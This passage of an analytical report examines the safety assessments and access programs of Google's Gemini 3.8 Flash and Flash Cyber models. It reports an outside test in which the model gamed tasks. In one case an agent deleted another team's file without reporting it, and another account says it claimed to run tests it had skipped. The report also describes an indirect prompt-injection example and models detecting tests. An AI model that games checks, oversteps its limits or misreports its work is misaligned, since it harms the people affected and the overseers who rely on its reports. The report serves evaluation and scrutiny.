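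| Financial help | Free cyber clinics, outside the program | $35 million in credits for open-source developers | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's figure covers both of its tiers and only one, Daybreak Red, is much like access to Flash Cyber. Daybreak Blue gives security teams OpenAI's general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds a model trained for security and permits offensive testing, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*. Companies must pass a business identity check and need separate approval for Red, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

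#### Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement was the most similar to Google's. Its public Fable 5 and restricted Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Mythos 5, and kept all traffic for 30 days. Google keeps the code it receives through CodeMender for at most seven days. Keeping data longer makes misuse easier to investigate, but a bank may not want details of its unpatched flaws on another company's servers for a month.

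Anthropic first gave access to a small group, then widened it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available in the company's Claude Security product, with partners' tools to follow. The $35 million fund Anthropic launched that day consists of credits for using Claude, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Security teams can now apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5.2.

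#### OpenAI

OpenAI went furthest in trying to reach small organisations. On 3 September, the day after Google launched Fairwind, OpenAI committed $1 billion to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) aims for the money to be used within six months, starting in the United States.

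Most of this is not cash. A billion dollars of subsidised access costs OpenAI less than that if it counts the credits at its normal prices, which include a profit margin. Applicants are not guaranteed credits. The training may prove as valuable as the credits. OpenAI began a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American organisation that shares threat information among public bodies, to teach staff at water systems and local governments how to check what the models find.

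OpenAI had already tried this on a smaller scale. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical help. OpenAI says teams used the support to find and fix flaws while water service continued.

OpenAI also lets security companies such as Accenture, Cisco and CrowdStrike use its cyber models on behalf of their customers. The partner controls the model and the customer gets the results (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). A small water company that could never run its own security team could hire one of these partners. This looks like the best answer so far to the complaint about small organisations, because it brings in skilled people along with the model, but it also gives the large security companies even more influence.

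### From Flash Cyber to the Gemini 4 models

Google next used the Fairwind Program to release its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to defenders first (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

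Google again gave cyber defenders access first when it released Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. *Google、「Gemini 4 Carbon」を発表。まずサイバー防御担当者向けに提供* (男子ハック, 2026) reports that Google also took part in the US government's voluntary testing before release. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November.

| Model | Vetted defenders | General release | Head start |
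|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 2 September | None announced | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 13 days |

Thirteen days is very little time to secure a large system. Even Chrome fixes typically take longer, and few hospitals or power companies can update their software as fast as Google. The safeguards on the public versions therefore have to preserve vetted defenders' advantage after the general release. If attackers get around those safeguards, most of that advantage is gone within two weeks.

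Flash Cyber may still be worth using for its lower cost. Carbon's introductory price was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, more than two and a half times the price of the ordinary 3.8 Flash. Partners may pay different rates for the cyber versions, however.

In November, Google offered Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators early access to CodeMender and a model called Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*. By then, Flash Cyber was no longer the strongest security model in the program, but Google was still admitting much the same kinds of organisations.

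## What do the safety assessments of the two models show?

Google DeepMind concluded, mainly from tests of 3.7 Flash, that Gemini 3.8 Flash was unlikely to reach any of the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The conclusion is plausible but hard to check, especially for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological weapons, where 3.7 Flash had already set off warnings. Google does not appear to have published any such assessment of Flash Cyber. In an outside test in December, 3.8 Flash cheated on tasks more often than any of the 19 other models compared.

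### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company checks its models for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. Version 3.1, from 17 April, covers three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. It also covers machine learning research, where the risk is that AI development speeds up too much for society to manage, and misalignment, where the risk is that a model undermines human control.

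The main thresholds are critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs), for harm that would be significant but not severe. Only CBRN and misalignment have a TCL, so cyber attacks have no lower level. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the CCLs, in case a model reaches a CCL before its next full assessment.

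| Threshold | What Google does when a model reaches it |
|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan |
| TCL | Develops safeguards in proportion to the risk and reviews the remaining risk before release |
| CCL | Does the same, but also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

For each CCL, the framework also recommends a level of security to stop thieves from copying the model's parameters.

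An alert doesn't block a release. Google can respond by moving the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. It can also release a model that has reached a CCL if it considers the safeguards good enough. In that decision, it may consider whether rivals already offer an equally capable model with weaker protection. This is realistic, because holding back one of two equivalent models protects few people, but it also means that a careless competitor can lower the standard Google applies.

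Google makes these judgements itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new TCLs but criticises the lack of outside accountability. The framework doesn't specify when external experts would take part, who can block a release, or how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm in practice.

### What the tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash found

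Google DeepMind tested 3.7 Flash against all the thresholds in August. The model reached two alert thresholds but no CCL or TCL.

| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Result for 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift CCL | Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| CBRN uplift TCL | Help the same people cause significant harm | Not reached |
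| Cyber uplift CCL | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add to severe harm | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Harmful manipulation CCL | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Below alert threshold |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Understand its situation and get around basic oversight | Not reached |
| Research acceleration CCL | Speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates | Below alert threshold |
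| Research automation CCL | Replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Below alert threshold |

In the CBRN tests, experts tried to get dangerous help from the model in two scenarios. On average, they got only modestly more than they could have found on the web, but some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google still placed the model below the CCL, partly because the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details, which an attacker without their expertise might not know to ask for.

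Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for the CCL, which covers severe harm, but not the TCL, the lower level for significant harm. This is odd, because an alert threshold just below the CCL should be harder to reach than the TCL. Google may have set the alert threshold cautiously, or the two levels may be based on different tests. It is hard to tell because the framework distinguishes only vaguely between significant and severe harm.

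The model card gives the outcome of the cyber attack tests but doesn't describe them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached the cyber alert threshold in February, according to *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents. At least six months later, Google's models had still not reached the CCL. The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL may be wider than the framework suggests, or Google may have adjusted the alert in the meantime.

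In studies of one-on-one conversations, 3.7 Flash had some influence on people's beliefs and behaviour, but not enough to trigger the alert. Google acknowledges that tests may not reveal everything a model can do.

The model could often detect that it was being tested, and was better at this than 3.1 Pro. A model that detects a test might behave better there than in ordinary use. 3.7 Flash could not get past the restrictions of the test environment, which is reassuring about its abilities but does not show how it would behave if it could.

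It did not set off the research alerts, because it still could not carry out a whole project on its own.

### Why Google did not repeat the full assessment

Google's framework requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another only if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

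Google DeepMind's card for 3.8 Flash reports no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" over 3.7 Flash in the framework's domains. It concludes from the August results that 3.8 Flash is also unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL.

The comparison with 3.7 Flash is sensible because Google had fully assessed that model. The framework compares new versions with the last fully assessed one, which keeps small gains from adding up unnoticed. If Google compared each version only with the one before, five gains of 4 points might each look small, despite adding up to 20.

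Google had also relied on another model's results in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Flash referred to tests of the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Applying an older model's results to a stronger successor, as Google did in September 2026, is riskier than applying a larger model's results to a smaller one.

### Does the conclusion fit the launch claims?

At launch, Google advertised large coding gains, rigorous cybersecurity training and agent loops that refined the models. The table shows some of the published gains alongside 3.7 Flash's result in each domain.

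| Domain | 3.7 Flash | Signs of improvement in September |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | At the alert threshold | Harder half of BioMysteryBench: 43.5% to 56.5%; LABBench2: 82.1% to 86.2% |
| Cyber attacks | At the alert threshold | Cybersecurity training of the shared core |
| Manipulation | Below the alert threshold | None in Google's launch table |
| AI research | Below the alert threshold | DeepSWE: 65.3% to 73.7%; Terminal-Bench 4.0: 11.2% to 19.1% |

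The biology gains are among the largest, but the tests cover legitimate research. A model can get better at analysing genetic data without becoming more useful for making a weapon, just as it can get better at adding features to a program without getting better at breaking into one.

Alternatively, 3.8 Flash may be more persistent rather than more capable, because extra steps can raise scores on long tasks. The framework calls for testing models with suitable tools and computing power, so the August tests may already have got 3.7 Flash to do what 3.8 Flash does by default.

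The definition of "material" may also help explain the statement in the model card. The framework's glossary defines an increase as material if Google believes it could undermine the case that the model's risk is acceptable. By that definition, a model could become much better at cyber attacks without a material increase, as long as it stayed safely below the CCL. The statement would then mean little more than that Google still considered the risk acceptable.

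It is also possible that Google did not examine the model very closely. The framework lets staff use a model's origin, size and general benchmark scores to judge whether it has changed materially. Lighter versions of the danger tests are optional. The model card for 3.8 Flash doesn't specify which of these Google used. If Google relied mainly on general benchmarks, it should explain why the gains on them did not count as a material change.

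Google's conclusion about AI research is probably right. 3.7 Flash lacked the ability to carry out long projects, and Google advertised that ability in 3.8 Flash, so some improvement is likely. But 3.8 Flash failed about four in five tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though agents were automating some parts of it. Argon is a much stronger model, so 3.8 Flash is unlikely to have produced such an acceleration a month earlier.

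The margin for error is smaller for CBRN and cyber attacks. Suppose the alert threshold is 60 points, the CCL is 70, and 3.7 Flash scored 62. A gain of 8 points would take its successor to the CCL. If the CCL were 90, the same gain would leave it 20 points short. Neither model card gives the actual figures.

To settle the question, Google could publish the scores of 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash and Flash Cyber on the same tests of dangerous capabilities, with the safeguards switched off. It should run each model both with the same token limit and with as many tokens as it normally uses, to separate ability from persistence. For the agent loops, the best evidence would be how much research time they saved, because the acceleration CCL depends on how much AI has sped up progress.

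### Flash Cyber has no published assessment

Google does not appear to have published a model card or framework report for 3.8 Flash Cyber. The model card for 3.8 Flash does not mention the Cyber model, and its list of places where customers can get 3.8 Flash does not include the Fairwind Program.

The results for 3.8 Flash don't necessarily apply to Flash Cyber, because Flash Cyber is specialised and has looser safeguards. There is evidence that such specialisation matters. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) tested the previous Cyber model without safety guardrails on finding critical flaws in complex code such as Chrome and Safari, and it did significantly better than 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. The September Cyber model also did better than 3.7 Flash at finding flaws.

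A material increase in cyber capability is therefore much more likely for Flash Cyber than for the ordinary 3.8 Flash. But finding flaws is only part of an attack, so these results don't show that Flash Cyber reached the CCL.

Google may have assessed the model without publishing the results. It may also have used an exception in the framework for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. The exception lets Google skip a full assessment if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. Google has not said whether it used the exception, which would be easier to justify if only a few of Fairwind's more than 650 partners had the model.

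Google's case for the release depends heavily on its vetting of users. Google could publish whether Flash Cyber reached the cyber CCL, and why it considers the vetting sufficient, without giving attackers useful details.

Google has faced complaints about missing safety documents before. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which critics said broke promises made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later published much more about some of its flagship models, including a separate report on severe risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

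The report on Argon runs to more than 90 pages and covers independent external testing, attempts to break the safeguards, and the Fairwind Program. Google at first withheld Argon from the public on safety grounds, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google also limited Flash Cyber to vetted users, but it published no comparable documentation.

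### Content safety fell in languages other than English

Apart from the framework, Google checks whether its models break its content rules, such as those on child safety. The table gives the changes in its automated test results, in percentage points. Lower is better in every row except tone.

| Test | 3.7 Flash compared with 3.6 Flash | 3.8 Flash compared with 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of text answers | +1.17 | −0.4 |
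| Safety across languages | −0.48 | +5.4 |
| Safety of answers about images | No change | 0.0 |
| Tone | −0.47 | +0.2 |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.84 | +1.1 |

The 5.4-point rise in violations in non-English languages is more than four times as large as any other change in the table, though Google DeepMind says that safety in these languages "regressed slightly". The model card doesn't give the starting rate. A rise from 2% to 7.4% would more than triple the violation rate, while a rise from 30% to 35.4% would increase it by 18%. The card also doesn't name the languages, so a company that wants to use the model in Polish or Hindi, for example, would have to run its own tests.

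Google expects automated results to vary somewhat, so its staff review the flagged answers. They found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives (harmless answers the software flagged by mistake) or not egregious.

This explanation is only partly reassuring. If Google used the same grading software for both models, false positives could explain the rise only if 3.8 Flash triggered them more often. "Not egregious" can also describe answers that break the rules, but not badly. The 3.7 Flash card uses the same wording to explain much smaller changes, so the explanation does not seem specific to this result.

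Specialists from outside the development team also tried to provoke harmful answers by hand. They found that 3.8 Flash followed the content rules at least as well as 3.7 Flash, and it met Google's child safety requirements. This suggests that the regression involved few dangerous answers, but Google doesn't say how much of the manual testing was in other languages.

### Resistance to hidden instructions

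Attackers can also try to manipulate an agent indirectly, by planting instructions in material it is likely to read. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* calls this an indirect prompt injection. For example, someone might ask an assistant to sort their email, and one message might contain hidden text telling it to forward every bank statement to another address.

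Google says the Gemini 3.8 models made "a significant leap" in resisting such attacks, as measured by Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company. An outside measurement is better evidence than an internal one, but the text of the announcement doesn't include the attackers' success rate, and a large improvement can still leave a serious risk.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that in a November competition, people trying to break 26 models succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. At that rate, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. The 2.8% is an average over many models, not a measure of prompt injection against 3.8 Flash, but it shows why even a low failure rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of messages.

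Google has written that prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on", so companies that use 3.8 Flash as an agent should still require approval for actions such as sending money or deleting files.

### An outside test of cheating

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December with a much worse result for Google. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs in a test of reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job. This was the highest rate of 20 models, according to *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com.

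| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

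Gray Swan's scenarios probably offer more tempting shortcuts than most real work, so the result doesn't mean that 3.8 Flash cheats on 63% of ordinary jobs. But the other models faced the same kind of temptation, most likely in the same scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private. The gap between 62.8% and 0.8% is far too large to be due to chance. The result is also consistent with the complaint from the programmer who found that 3.8 Flash had claimed to run tests it had skipped.

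Google's September assessment might not have caught this, because its framework covers whether a model is able to get around oversight, while Gray Swan measured how often the model cheats when it has the chance. The 3.8 Flash card reports no test of that kind. Google did assess "specification gaming, cheating and overreach" in its October report on Argon, and both of the newer Gemini models in the table cheated much less.

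This gives customers a good reason to move to Hydrogen. Those who stay should keep the agent away from the tests used to evaluate its work and check its results separately.

### What European law required

The European Union's AI Act applies to every general-purpose model that a company places on the EU market. According to TNW, the basic duties under Article 53 are to provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models in July 2025.

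The law sets further duties related to large-scale harm for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the company must then notify the European Commission within two weeks.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. A model that used 100 billion parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. With 30 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, it would need about 3.6 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Google has not disclosed these numbers for 3.8 Flash or said whether the model crosses the threshold.

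Developers of systemic-risk models also have to assess and reduce those risks. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows that this work can include safety reports on each model, independent assessors and monitoring after release.

The Act does not require Google to publish everything it documents. Of the three basic duties TNW lists, only the training-data summary is explicitly public. Google's summary predates 3.8 Flash. That doesn't necessarily break the law, since Google may treat 3.8 Flash as a later version of a model the summary already covers. But the summary therefore contains nothing specific about the cybersecurity training Google advertised in September.
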